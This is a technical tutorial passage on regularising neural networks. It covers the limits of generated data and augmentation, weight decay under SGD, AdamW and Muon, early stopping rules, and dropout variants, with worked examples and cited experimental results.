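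- *VECT-GAN* (2025) expanded measurements of 80 tablets to several hundred with generated ones. Real data of the same size gave a slightly lower error. The difference was not statistically significant, but such a small dataset could easily hide a real one.
- *AugGen* (2025) found that adding about 600,000 generated faces to 160,000 real images improved face recognition as much as adding 110,000 real ones. Each real image was worth between five and six generated ones.

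More generated data is not always better. *IT-OSE* (2026) proposes choosing how much to use by discounting generated examples according to how much they overlap with the real ones.

Generated data can also narrow a dataset by under-representing rare cases. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans, of which 20 show a rare condition, and a generator produces that condition in only 0.5% of its scans. After the team adds 9,000 generated scans, the condition appears in 65 of 10,000, so its share has fallen from 2% to 0.65%. The 45 generated cases are also variations on the same 20 patients. The team could generate a fixed number of scans of each condition, but those would still be variations on the same patients.

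To check whether generated data has narrowed the training set, a team can compare each subgroup's share of the data before and after adding it, then compare accuracy on each subgroup of a real validation set. As with other preprocessing, the generator should learn only from the training set.

Adding generated images may also fail to remove a shortcut. Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, used an image generator to put birds from the Waterbirds dataset in front of new backgrounds. The dataset consists mostly of waterbirds on water and land birds on land. When they trained on the generated images with a method that gives most weight to the worst-performing group, worst-group accuracy was 89.6%, compared with 91.6% for the same method without generated images. Worst-group accuracy rose to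 92.5% when they first trained the network to give similar representations to the same bird on different backgrounds.

### Alterations that change the label

Augmentation can harm training when it changes what an image shows but not its label. A 6 rotated by half a turn becomes a 9, so keeping the label "6" teaches the network a mistake. Mirroring likewise turns a b into a d. When Geiping and colleagues applied random horizontal flips to 48,000 handwritten letters, the network did only about as well as one trained on 7,700 unaugmented letters. With photographs, the same flips had helped nearly as much as doubling the number of images.

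Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun proved in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* that if an alteration changes the correct answer while the training label stays the same, a network that fits the altered data perfectly must be wrong about some inputs. How far an alteration can go without changing the answer depends on the class. A small rotation is safe for every digit, and a large one is safe for a 0 but not for a 6.

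The best way to check that augmentation hasn't made labels wrong is to show someone a few hundred altered examples without their labels and ask for the correct label. If the person's answers match the existing labels on 200 random examples, the true rate of wrong labels is probably below 1.5%. The sample should include every class. A quicker test is to run a network trained without augmentation on altered validation images and look for classes where its accuracy drops sharply. A person should still look at those images, because the drop may only mean that they are unfamiliar to the network.

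### Policies too strong for the network

Augmentation makes the training task harder, and a small network may lack the capacity to learn it. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues trained two networks to recognise spoken commands. Mixup with α = 0.2 cut the test error of the larger one, VGG-11, from 4.6% to 3.4%, but raised the error of the smaller one, LeNet, from 10.3% to 11.3%.

Geiping and colleagues' results show the same pattern. For a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights, adding TrivialAugment to flips and crops raised the effective size of the training data from 3.8 to about 4 times its actual size. For a ResNet-8 with 78,000 weights, trained for four times as long, it lowered the effective size from 3.8 to 2.9 times the actual size.

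To check for this problem, a team can train the network with and without the augmentation policy and compare the errors on the unaltered training images. If the policy raises this error a lot and validation error rises too, the network is underfitting, and the usual remedies apply, starting with a weaker policy.

### Losses hidden in the average

An augmentation policy can raise average accuracy while making some classes worse. Balestriero and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with crops of varying strength, 20 times for each setting. Stronger crops raised average accuracy, but accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46% and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%. The harm carried over when they reused the trained networks on another dataset, where accuracy on one class fell from 70% to 30%. Weight decay and dropout also helped some classes and hurt others.

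Kirichenko and colleagues traced much of this to overlap between labels. Cropping a photograph of a car may leave only a wheel, still labelled "car", so the network learns to classify pictures from the "wheel" class as cars. ImageNet also has near-identical classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and pictures that show two classes at once. When they accepted any label that human annotators had judged correct, the average loss on the 50 worst-affected classes fell from 5 points to 1, and the number of classes losing more than 4 points fell from 83 to 37. Accuracy on "barn spider" was now highest with the strongest crops.

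The remaining losses are real mistakes. Among the most affected classes, about 53% of confusions were between similar objects, such as a frying pan and a wok, and about 10% were between unrelated ones, such as a bath towel and a pillow.

Balestriero and colleagues switched off cropping for the classes it harmed, but accuracy on those classes fell further. Because the classes overlap, the network still saw cropped cars that looked like wheels. Kirichenko and colleagues instead weakened the crops for the 50 classes with the largest increase in images wrongly assigned to them, such as "car" in this example.

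| Crops | Accuracy, all classes | Accuracy, 50 most harmed classes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, keeping at least 8% of the image | 76.8% | 53.9% |
| Mild, keeping at least 60% | 74.7% | 59.1% |
| Standard, but none for the harmed classes | 76.1% | 43.0% |
| Standard, but weaker for the 50 classes with the most new false positives | 76.7% | 56.3% |

One remedy recovered nearly half of the accuracy lost on the classes that augmentation had harmed, and barely lowered average accuracy. Methods that mix training examples can also harm some classes, according to *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023). *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) describes a training method that reduced the differences in accuracy between classes on five datasets.

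Kirichenko and colleagues recommend training a second network with milder augmentation and comparing how many examples of each class the two networks miss and how many examples of other classes they wrongly assign to it. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so a 4-point change in a class's accuracy is two images, and it is worth repeating the comparison over several seeds before changing the augmentation policy for that class.

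## Setting weight decay and deciding when to stop training

Unlike augmentation, which changes the training data, weight decay and early stopping limit how far the weights move. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, while early stopping ends training sooner. On a simple loss, the two methods have almost the same effect.

### The weight decay update

Weight decay starts as a penalty on large weights, with a strength λ:

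penalised loss = loss + (λ/2) × sum of squared weights

For a single weight w, the slope of the penalty is λw. A gradient step with learning rate η therefore becomes

new w = w − η × (gradient + λw) = (1 − ηλ) × w − η × gradient

Each step multiplies the weight by 1 − ηλ and then applies the usual gradient update. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the factor is 0.99995. If the gradient from the data is always zero, the weight halves in about 14,000 steps, or 28 epochs of 500 steps.

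A value of λ copied from a paper may need converting. Qasim and Javed (2026), in *Adaptive Norm-Based Regularization for Neural Networks*, omit the factor of ½ from the penalty, so each step multiplies the weights by 1 − 2ηλ. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, do not multiply λ by the learning rate when shrinking the weights, so their λ corresponds to the product ηλ here.

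### Which directions shrink most

Near a minimum, the loss along one direction in the space of weights is roughly (h/2)(w − w*)². Here w* is the value that training would reach without a penalty, and h is the curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises as w moves away from w*. With the penalty, the slope is zero when h(w − w*) + λw = 0, which gives

w = h/(h + λ) × w*

With λ = 1, weight decay shrinks the component of the weights along a direction of curvature 10 to 10/11, or 0.91, of its unpenalised value, and the component along a direction of curvature 0.1 to 0.1/1.1, or 0.09.

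This is useful because noise does the most damage in flat directions. The *Weight Decay* section of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a model that reads two thermometers hanging side by side. Weights of 1 and 1 have the same sum as weights of 501 and −499, and on a small noisy sample the second pair may fit slightly better. If the thermometers then disagree by 0.1 degrees, the first model's output moves by 0.1 and the second's by about 50. The sum of the two readings varies a lot in the training data, so its direction has high curvature and decay barely changes the weights along it. The difference between the readings hardly varies, so decay shrinks the weights along that direction almost to zero.

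### Why stopping early does nearly the same

Suppose gradient descent starts at w = 0 on the same loss without a penalty. Each step covers a share ηh of the remaining distance to w*, so after t steps

w = (1 − (1 − ηh)^t) × w*

In a direction where the loss has low curvature h, t steps of gradient descent from zero with learning rate η bring the weight to about ηth × w*, where w* is the value that minimises the training loss. Weight decay with coefficient λ leaves the weight at about h/λ × w*. The two match when λ is roughly 1/(ηt), so in these directions, stopping after 20 steps at a learning rate of 0.05 has about the same effect as weight decay with λ = 1.

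| Curvature h | Share kept by weight decay, λ = 1 | Share reached after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.095 |

Early stopping leaves weights in steep directions closer to their full values than weight decay does, but the two methods treat flat directions almost identically. For linear regression trained with very small steps, Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) proved in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* that, with λ matched in this way, the expected squared error of the stopped weights is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression. When both methods use their best settings and the error is averaged over possible true weights, the ratio is at most 1.22.

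The textbook's experiment shows the same similarity. It fits 200 weights to 300 examples with very noisy targets, using a learning rate of η = 0.05 and 15 steps per epoch. The expected loss is 1.5 for a model that ignores the inputs and 0.5 for the true weights. The table gives the validation loss from four runs, each in a different software library.

| Run | No decay, after 50 epochs | No decay, best epoch | λ = 1/3, after 50 epochs |
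|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.610 | 0.891 (epoch 2) | 0.874 |
| 2 | 1.459 | 0.896 (epoch 2) | 0.864 |
| 3 | 1.075 | 0.810 (epoch 3) | 0.749 |
| 4 | 1.795 | 1.026 (epoch 2) | 1.041 |

For λ = 1/3, the matching rule gives 60 steps, or four epochs, which is within a factor of two of the best epochs. The value 1/3 comes from a formula for linear models, λ = σ²/(nτ²), where σ² is the variance of the noise, n is the number of examples and τ is the typical size of the true weights. Under this formula, λ should be larger when the labels are noisier and smaller when there is more data.

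Weight decay and early stopping have similar effects, so using both adds little once one of them is well tuned. In a simulated regression in *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024), early stopping helped only when the regularisation penalty was below its best value.

The equivalence between early stopping and weight decay assumes that the weights start at zero. If they start anywhere else, early stopping keeps them near their initial values, while weight decay still pulls them towards zero. This makes early stopping a natural choice for fine-tuning a pretrained network, whose initial weights are worth preserving.

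### Adam and AdamW

Adding the penalty to the loss is equivalent to shrinking the weights directly under plain gradient descent, but not under Adam, a widely used optimiser that gives every weight its own step size. Adam keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient, and moves the weight by η × m/√v. If the loss includes the penalty, the gradient includes λw, so Adam divides that term by √v too.

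Suppose two weights both equal 1, with λ = 0.01 and η = 0.001. Their gradients average out to zero, but the typical gradient size is 1 for the first weight and 0.1 for the second. The penalty reduces the first weight by about 0.00001 per step and the second by about 0.0001, so the weight with the larger gradients gets a tenth of the regularisation even though λ is the same for both.

Loshchilov and Hutter's AdamW takes weight decay out of Adam's running averages. Most software computes each step as follows.

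1. Compute the gradient g of the loss alone, without the penalty.
2. Update the averages: m = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g and v = β₂v + (1 − β₂)g². The usual values of β₁ and β₂ are 0.9 and 0.999.
3. Divide m by 1 − β₁^t and v by 1 − β₂^t, where t is the step number, because both averages start at zero and are too small at first.
4. Set the new weight to w − η × m/(√v + ε) − ηλw, where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

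Both weights in the example now shrink by 0.00001 per step.

Loshchilov and Hutter compared the two versions on CIFAR-10 with a 26-layer network. Even at its best setting, Adam with the penalty did no better than Adam without it, while AdamW did about as well as gradient descent with momentum. In runs of 1,800 epochs at the default learning rate, AdamW's test error was about 15% lower than Adam's in relative terms, both on CIFAR-10 and on a version of ImageNet with tiny images. The advantage may not extend to every task. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that a plain penalty improved the training loss of a small language model just as decoupled decay did. AdamW is still the safer default, because its λ shrinks every weight by the same proportion. In many libraries, the "weight decay" option of plain Adam applies the penalty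 instead.

### Normalisation layers and the effective learning rate

The argument about shrinking flat directions is much weaker for networks with normalisation layers. Doubling all the weights into a normalised neuron doubles its weighted sum, and the normalisation cancels the change. The network's output depends on the direction of that weight vector but not its length, so shortening the vector cannot by itself make the network simpler.

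The length of the weight vector still affects training. Doubling it halves the gradient, and a step of a given size then turns the vector through half the angle. Under plain gradient descent, the same learning rate η therefore turns the vector only a quarter as far. Researchers describe this as a lower effective learning rate, proportional to η divided by the squared length. For optimisers such as Adam, whose step size hardly depends on the size of the gradient, the effective learning rate is roughly η divided by the length.

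Without weight decay, the effective learning rate of a normalised weight vector keeps falling, because the gradient is at right angles to the vector and every step makes it slightly longer. Decay shortens the vector, and the two effects eventually balance. If each step moves the vector sideways by a fraction r of its length, the squared length grows by a share r², while decay cuts it by a share of about 2ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay coefficient. At balance, r = √(2ηλ). With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, r is 0.01, and the vector turns by about 0.6 degrees per step. Quadrupling either η or λ doubles the angle.

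Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, derived versions of this formula for several optimisers by treating the updates as pure noise, and found that these versions predicted the behaviour of real networks well. Under AdamW, all normalised weight vectors end up turning by the same angle at each step. Under Adam with a penalty, the angle depends on the size of the gradients, so some layers turn faster than others. Kosson and colleagues attribute part of AdamW's advantage to this difference.

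Reaching this balance takes on the order of 1/(2ηλ) steps, or 10,000 in the example. An image transformer in *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) had not settled after 300 epochs on ImageNet. A network's last layer usually has no normalisation after it, so weight decay there still limits the size of the scores and therefore the network's confidence.

### Limiting capacity or changing the optimisation

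Researchers disagree about why weight decay lowers test error. In the classical account, it limits capacity, because a network with small weights can represent fewer functions, so it fits less noise. Weight decay works this way in the linear experiment above. Qasim and Javed report further support from small datasets with correlated inputs, such as gene measurements used to classify leukaemia cells. Penalties adapted to the correlations performed better on unseen data than the standard ones.

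Weight decay can also simplify deep networks by lowering the rank of their weight matrices, which is the number of independent patterns a matrix can pass on. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (2024) reports this effect in the attention layers of transformers. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that more decay gives lower rank, that moderate decay can score better than none, and that too much makes the weights collapse. A better score alongside a lower rank does not show that the lower rank caused the improvement.

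D'Angelo and colleagues make the strongest case that decay works by changing the course of training. They trained a ResNet-18 on between 10,000 and 5 million small synthetic images, always for 5 million steps. On the smaller sets, the network reached zero training error even with decay, but decay still lowered the test error. With 5 million images, the network saw each one only once, so there was almost no generalisation gap, yet decay still helped slightly. Some networks trained with different learning rates also ended with the same training loss and weight norm but different test errors, so small weights cannot be the whole explanation.

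One conjecture is that weight decay keeps the weights from growing, which keeps the training loss from falling to zero. On this account, the gradients then stay noisy, and the noise steers training towards networks whose outputs are less sensitive to changes in the weights. Measurements of that sensitivity support the conjecture.

They tested this more directly on a language model. They trained the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2 without decay, but adjusted the learning rate at every step to match the effective learning rate of a run with decay. The two loss curves coincided, but only in full 32-bit precision. In the 16-bit format that most training uses, the runs without decay diverged, so decay was still useful in practice.

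Weight decay can also affect the stability of training. Gradient descent becomes unstable when the steepest curvature of the loss exceeds about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and training tends to climb to that limit and hover there. In *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026) found that decay slowed the climb in all their networks and damped the oscillations in convolutional ones. In a fully connected network with a limit of 100, the curvature settled at about 80 with decay of 0.02. They report that decay this strong did not harm the test loss, but this does not show that the lower curvature improved it.

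The two accounts fit different situations. D'Angelo and colleagues call weight decay "never useful" as an explicit regulariser in their abstract but "seldom valuable" in their conclusions. The second phrase is easier to defend, because they studied image networks and language models, not small tables of noisy measurements. Opperman and colleagues tested ten datasets and found that a penalty term helped on the numeric ones but not on images. With a few hundred patients and many correlated measurements, a team can expect decay to limit how much the network fits noise. A team training a large normalised network should treat decay as a second control on the learning rate.

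### Weight decay under Muon

Muon, an optimiser now common for the hidden layers of large language models, makes updates whose size hardly depends on the size of the gradient. Its developers first proposed it without weight decay, but decay clearly affects training with Muon because it shrinks the weights, which makes each update larger relative to them. Halving the weights doubles the relative size of each update.

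In *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining*, Arefin, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1.4 billion weights and applied weight decay only for the first 44% of the run. At that point its weights were 12–16% as large as those of a model trained without decay, and its validation loss was 0.26 higher. Its loss fell below the other model's only after 73% of training and finished 0.0275 lower. In separate tests on models of up to that size, a short period of decay at the start of training helped, while an equally strong period starting 60% of the way through hurt.

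This supports the optimisation account, though the timing alone is not conclusive. Decay also matters most at the start in image classification. According to *Understanding Decoupled and Early Weight Decay* (2020), one reason is that weights that have already grown take many epochs to shrink. In the Muon experiment, the models with early decay also ended with smaller weights, so limited capacity could still explain their advantage.

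Arefin and colleagues therefore held the size of the weights fixed in a smaller model and copied only the relative step sizes from the earlier runs. The steps from the run with early decay lowered the final loss by 0.022 to 0.023, compared with 0.017 in the original experiment. Arefin and colleagues do not claim to know why these steps work better.

A new form of weight decay can look better than it is if the baseline is badly tuned. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) proposes scaling Muon's weight decay down as the learning rate falls. Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, compared this with constant decay on small language models. With the same settings for both, scaled decay was better by 0.035 bits per byte of text. With the best settings for each, the difference was 0.0026, so more than nine-tenths of the gain had come from a badly tuned baseline. The remaining advantage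 was consistent over four seeds and grew with model size, but the largest model had only 15 million active weights.

### Choosing a value

Decay should usually apply only to the weights that multiply inputs. Teams commonly exempt:

- biases, the constants that a layer adds to its sums;
- the scale and shift values inside normalisation layers;
- sometimes the embeddings, which turn words into numbers, and the output layer, both of which Arefin and colleagues left out.

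A bias affects only one output, so it contributes little to overfitting, and shrinking it can cause underfitting. If a model predicts temperatures in kelvin, for example, shrinking its output bias would pull every prediction towards absolute zero. The textbook chapter *Regularization for Deep Learning* recommends the same λ for all remaining layers as a reasonable start, because a separate value for each layer makes the search much larger.

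Useful values of λ differ between optimisers, mostly because their learning rates differ. The ranges below are based on values tested in the studies in this section, and assume that the software shrinks the weights by a fraction ηλ at each step.

| Optimiser | Range of λ to search |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum, images | 0.0001 to 0.02 |
| AdamW | 0.01 to 0.3, with 0.1 typical for language models |
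| Muon | 0.01 to 0.2, or up to 0.3 for a short period at the start of training |

The product of λ and the learning rate is usually the better quantity to search over. For example, a λ of 0.0005 with a learning rate of 0.1 gives a product of 0.00005, close to the 0.00006 given by a λ of 0.1 with a learning rate of 0.0006. D'Angelo and colleagues found that settings with the same product gave similar test errors, and Xin notes that good settings lie on a narrow diagonal in a plot of λ against the learning rate. Loshchilov and Hutter found that AdamW lets people tune the two separately, but their λ already stands for the product.

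Xin's search is a good example to follow. It tries three learning rates, each double the last, and for each one varies ηλ, the product of learning rate and weight decay, by factors of two. If the best result is at the edge of the grid, the grid needs extending. Three learning rates with five products each take 15 runs, and a run with no decay shows whether decay helps.

The best value does not carry over reliably to other runs. Loshchilov and Hutter found that longer training needs less decay, and suggested making λ proportional to 1/√(number of steps), so quadrupling the number of steps halves λ. They based this on few experiments. Xin extrapolated the best product from two model sizes to a third and overshot by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5.

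The learning curves show when λ is far off.

| | Too little decay | Too much decay |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Falls close to zero | Levels off while still high |
| Validation loss | Stalls or rises while training loss falls | Stays high, close to training loss |
| Size of the weights | Keeps growing | Drops fast, sometimes almost to zero |

The training loss in these plots should leave out the penalty, or it will look worse as λ rises. Values of λ should be compared at the end of the full schedule, because a high loss in the middle of a run does not prove that λ is too large. In the GPT-2 experiments, the runs with weight decay had a higher training loss for much of training but a lower one at the end, after the learning rate had fallen.

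### A rule for stopping

A stopping rule needs a quantity to monitor, a patience value and a saved copy of the best weights. Khapra's *Early stopping* defines patience as the number of checks without improvement allowed before training stops.

1. After each epoch, measure performance on the validation set with dropout and augmentation switched off. Monitor accuracy if only the chosen label matters, the loss if someone will use the probabilities, and worst-group accuracy if a subgroup is at risk.
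2. Save the weights whenever the result beats the best so far.
3. Stop after p epochs in a row without a new best. For a run of about a hundred epochs, p = 10 is a sensible start.
4. Restore the saved weights, and use the test set only then.

Suppose the validation error after successive epochs is 12.0%, 10.1%, 9.4%, 9.6%, 9.5% and 9.7%, and the patience is 3. The run stops after the sixth epoch and restores the weights from the third, because the final weights have had three more epochs in which to overfit. The 9.4% is a slightly optimistic estimate of the error on new data, because it is the lowest of six noisy scores.

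### Protection against wrong labels

Early stopping should help with wrong labels because the loss curves more sharply in the direction that fits a pattern shared by many examples than in the direction that fits one wrong label, so gradient descent learns the pattern faster. If ηh, the learning rate times the curvature, is 0.1 for the pattern and 0.001 for the wrong label, then after 50 steps the network has learned over 99% of the pattern and about 5% of the wrong label.

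Experiments support this. In the textbook's regression, the loss on new data was lowest after two or three epochs, before the model had fitted the noise. Arpit and colleagues found that validation accuracy in deep networks also peaked while the networks still mispredicted many of the random labels. Both tests used random errors, and stopping early gives no such protection against systematic labelling mistakes, which a network may learn early. Networks also take longer to learn genuine rare cases, so stopping early can leave these unlearned along with the wrong labels.

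The validation labels may also contain random errors. Suppose there are ten classes and 20% of the labels are wrong, spread evenly over the nine incorrect classes. A true accuracy difference of 5 percentage points between two epochs then becomes a measured difference of 3.9 points on average. The best epoch still has the highest measured accuracy on average, but finding it takes more validation examples.

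### What early stopping costs

Examples held back for validation can't be used for training. Holding back 5,000 of 50,000 images raises a generalisation gap of 7 points to about 7.4, if the gap shrinks with the square root of the amount of data. Many teams need a validation set anyway to choose their settings. Once the best stopping point is known, the study notes *Goodfellow Deep Learning — Chapter 7.8* list two options: keeping the best weights, or retraining from the start on all the data for the same length of time. When retraining, it makes sense to match the number of epochs rather than steps, because the best λ in the linear model is proportional to 1/n, so the matching number of steps grows in proportion to the data. However, no validation data remain to check the retrained network.

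The larger risk is missing a later improvement. Validation error can fall again after rising, as in double descent and grokking, but late improvements more often come from the learning rate schedule. Many runs keep the learning rate high until near the end, and much of the improvement comes when it is lowered. D'Angelo and colleagues took GPT-2 runs at several points and continued them with a tiny learning rate. Some runs that had a higher loss than others before the change had a lower loss after it. A patience rule would have used the loss before the change. In the Muon experiment, the run that finished ahead was behind at 44% of training, so anyone who compared the two runs then would have discarded it.

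A patience rule therefore suits runs with a constant learning rate, including much fine-tuning. If the learning rate follows a planned schedule, it is better to complete the schedule and keep the best saved weights. The length of the schedule then becomes a setting to tune. To train for less time, it is better to use a shorter schedule that still ends with a low learning rate than to cut a long one short.

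## Using dropout

Dropout, unlike weight decay and early stopping, adds noise inside the network, so training has to find weights that work even when some activations are missing. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) gave the method its standard form in *Dropout*.

### The algorithm

Let p be the drop rate, the probability of dropping an activation. For each training example at each step, the program does the following.

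1. Set each activation in the layer to zero with probability p, independently of the others.
2. Divide the surviving activations by 1 − p.
3. Compute the output, the loss and the gradient as usual. A dropped unit contributes nothing, so its weights get no update from that example.

When the network is in use, or when a team measures its validation error, dropout is off and every activation passes through unchanged.

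The division in step 2 keeps the average signal the same in training and in use. Suppose three units have activations of 1, 2 and 3, and a unit in the next layer adds them with weights of 1, giving a total of 6. With p = 0.5, dropping the second unit turns the activations into 2, 0 and 6, and the total becomes 8. The eight equally likely patterns of dropped units give totals of 0, 2, 4, 6, 6, 8, 10 and 12, which average 6. Without the division, the average would be 3, and the next layer would receive signals twice as large in use as in training.

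Srivastava and colleagues shrank the weights after training instead of rescaling during it, which has the same effect. Their p is the probability of keeping a unit, so their p of 0.8 is a drop rate of 0.2 in most current software. A common bug is to leave dropout on after training. Running the same input through the network twice reveals this bug, because the outputs will differ.

### The two original explanations

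In ordinary training, each unit adjusts to what all the others are doing, so some units learn to correct the mistakes of particular other units. Srivastava and colleagues argued that these dependencies fit the training data but fail on new data. Dropout randomly removes units during training, so each unit has to be useful in combination with many different sets of other units.

As evidence, they trained two small networks to compress and reconstruct handwritten digits. Without dropout, the individual units detected nothing recognisable. With dropout, they detected edges, strokes and spots. But the two networks had similar reconstruction errors on test images, so the experiment does not show that the cleaner features improved performance.

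The other explanation is that dropout acts as an ensemble that takes little computation. A layer of n units has 2ⁿ possible patterns of dropped units, and each pattern defines a thinned network that shares its weights with the others. Each training step updates a few of these networks, and the full network then approximates the average of all their predictions. On MNIST, Srivastava and colleagues found that they had to average the predictions of about 50 randomly thinned networks to match the full network, and that adding more brought no clear improvement.

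### Dropout in linear regression

For linear regression, dropout on the inputs is equivalent to a penalty on the weights. The model predicts the sum of wⱼxⱼ, where wⱼ is the weight on input xⱼ. Dropout turns xⱼ into xⱼ/(1 − p) with probability 1 − p, and into zero otherwise. The average is still xⱼ, and the variance is

(1 − p) × (xⱼ/(1 − p))² − xⱼ² = p/(1 − p) × xⱼ²

As with augmented copies of an image, the average squared error is the squared error of the average prediction plus the variance of the prediction. The program drops inputs independently, so their variances add up. For one example with target y, this gives

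average loss = (y − sum of wⱼxⱼ)² + p/(1 − p) × sum of wⱼ²xⱼ²

Summed over the training set, the penalty is p/(1 − p) times the sum of the squared weights, with each squared weight first multiplied by the sum of its input's squared values. In the three-unit example, p/(1 − p) is 1, so the penalty is 1 + 4 + 9 = 14, which equals the variance of the eight totals.

Plain weight decay penalises all weights equally, so its effect depends on the units of the inputs, such as whether a length is in metres or centimetres. The dropout penalty does not depend on units, because the weight shrinks by the same factor as the input grows. If the inputs average zero and are uncorrelated, the best weight under dropout is 1 − p times its unpenalised value, where p is the dropout rate, however much the input varies.

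Dropout shrinks a signal much less when many inputs carry it than when only one does. If d inputs carry the same signal, the penalty is lowest when they share the weight equally, and their combined weight is then 1/(1 + p/((1 − p)d)) of its unpenalised value. With p = 0.5, this is 50% for one input, 67% for two and 91% for ten. This result makes the argument about unreliable partners precise.

### What carries over to deep networks

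The formula also holds for dropout on the last hidden layer of a network with a linear output and squared error, with the activations in place of the inputs. But here training can lower the penalty by changing the activations as well as the weights. When non-linear layers follow the dropout, there is generally no exact formula, and Srivastava and colleagues note that the available approximations get worse with depth.

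The penalty may also matter little in large networks. In the example of shared signals, a thousand units with p = 0.5 would lose only 0.1% of the signal. *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime* (Chizat, Marion and Yesbay, 2025) proves that in very wide two-layer networks the penalty remains only at impractically small learning rates. *Dropout and Random Gradient Masking Are Asymptotically Equivalent in Large ResNets* (Maass and Chizat, 2026) extends the result to networks that are both deep and wide, for a fixed drop rate and under smoothness conditions that exclude some standard layers.

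In the limit of very large networks, dropout reduces to random gradient masking, which randomly skips some units' updates and enlarges the rest. Neither original explanation of dropout fits this, because the network always runs with all its units present. According to Maass and Chizat, small experiments suggest that masking alone works about as well as dropout, but why it helps is an open question. Because these results are about very large networks, they don't rule out a useful penalty in a small one.

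### The 2014 results

Srivastava and colleagues reported gains from dropout on image, speech and text tasks. The table gives test error for their dropout networks and for comparable networks without dropout, though the designs sometimes differed.

| Dataset | Without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Street View house numbers | 3.95% | 2.55% |
| CIFAR-10 | 14.98% | 12.61% |
| CIFAR-100 | 43.48% | 37.20% |
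| TIMIT (speech sounds) | 23.4% | 21.8% |
| Reuters (news topics) | 31.05% | 29.62% |

These networks predate batch normalisation, and the CIFAR networks were trained without data augmentation, so the gains don't reliably show how much dropout would improve a modern image network. Srivastava and colleagues suggested that the gain on Reuters was small because 200,000 training articles left little overfitting to prevent.

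They trained the same network on between 100 and 50,000 MNIST digits, with and without dropout, to test the effect of training set size. Dropout did not help with 100 or 500 digits, because the network could memorise so few examples despite the noise dropout adds. The benefit grew with the training set, then shrank once there was enough data to limit overfitting anyway. The amount of data at which dropout helps most depends on the network and the drop rate, so a smaller network might have benefited at 500 digits. Opperman and colleagues also found in 2026 tests that dropout may be ineffective on smaller models and datasets.

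### Early and late dropout

Modern image networks show the same dependence on data and size. In *Dropout Reduces Underfitting*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, on ImageNet. The best drop rate fell as the training set grew or the network shrank, and reached zero in some cases. They call a network overfitting if standard dropout improves its accuracy on new data, and underfitting if it is more accurate without dropout.

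For underfitting networks, they proposed using dropout only at the start of training, typically for the first 50 of 300 or 600 epochs. For overfitting networks, they proposed using it only after the first 50 epochs. The table gives ImageNet accuracy with stochastic depth, a form of dropout that skips whole layers.

| Network | None | Throughout | Early only | Late only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T (small) | 73.9% | 72.6% | 74.4% | not tested |
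| Mixer-S (small) | 71.0% | 70.5% | 71.7% | not tested |
| ViT-B (large) | 77.0% | 81.6% | not tested | 82.3% |
| Mixer-B (large) | 76.0% | 78.0% | not tested | 78.6% |

Early dropout also lowered the small networks' final training loss, so it helped them fit the data. Whether to use dropout at all matters far more than the schedule. Ordinary dropout at a rate of just 0.1 throughout training cut ViT-T's accuracy from 73.9% to 67.9%, while the early schedules gained less than a point. Each result is the mean of three runs, and the standard deviation between seeds was about 0.14 points on average. Late dropout brought no significant gain on two other large networks, ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B.

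Liu and colleagues attribute the benefit of early dropout to its effect on gradients. During roughly the first 1,000 steps, dropout made the gradients of different batches point in more similar directions, closer to the gradient of the whole training set. This explanation is incomplete, because the training loss was no lower while dropout was on. In *STLM Engineering Report*, Hillier, Guertler and colleagues (2024) found only a weak gain from early dropout in small language models, whose gradient directions varied more with dropout than without it.

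### Dropping larger pieces

Stochastic depth suits residual networks, in which each block adds a correction to its input, so that output = input + f(input). During training, the program sets a block's f(input) to zero for each example with probability p, and otherwise divides it by 1 − p. The input still bypasses f through the skip connection, so the network keeps working with fewer layers. The drop rate p usually rises evenly from near zero at the first block to a maximum at the last, and the quoted rate is usually this maximum. In a 12-block network with a maximum of 0.4, about 9.6 blocks are active on average. The best rates in Liu and colleagues' experiments were 0.4 for ViT-B and 0.2 for Mixer-B.

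Channel dropout, also called spatial dropout, is designed for convolutional networks. Each channel is a map of where some feature appears in the image, and neighbouring values in a map are usually similar. If ordinary dropout at a rate of 0.1 removes one value, about seven of its eight neighbours survive and carry nearly the same information. Channel dropout removes the whole map instead. DropBlock is a compromise that removes a contiguous region of the map.

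### Attention and low-rank fine-tuning

In a transformer's attention layer, each word's new representation is a weighted average of information from other words, and the weights add up to 1. Attention dropout randomly sets some of these weights to zero and divides the rest by 1 − p, where p is the dropout rate. Suppose the weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and p is 0.1. Dropping the largest weight leaves a total of 0.3/0.9, or about 0.33, while dropping the smallest leaves a total of 1. The noise is strong when attention concentrates on one word, which is a reason to start with a low rate.

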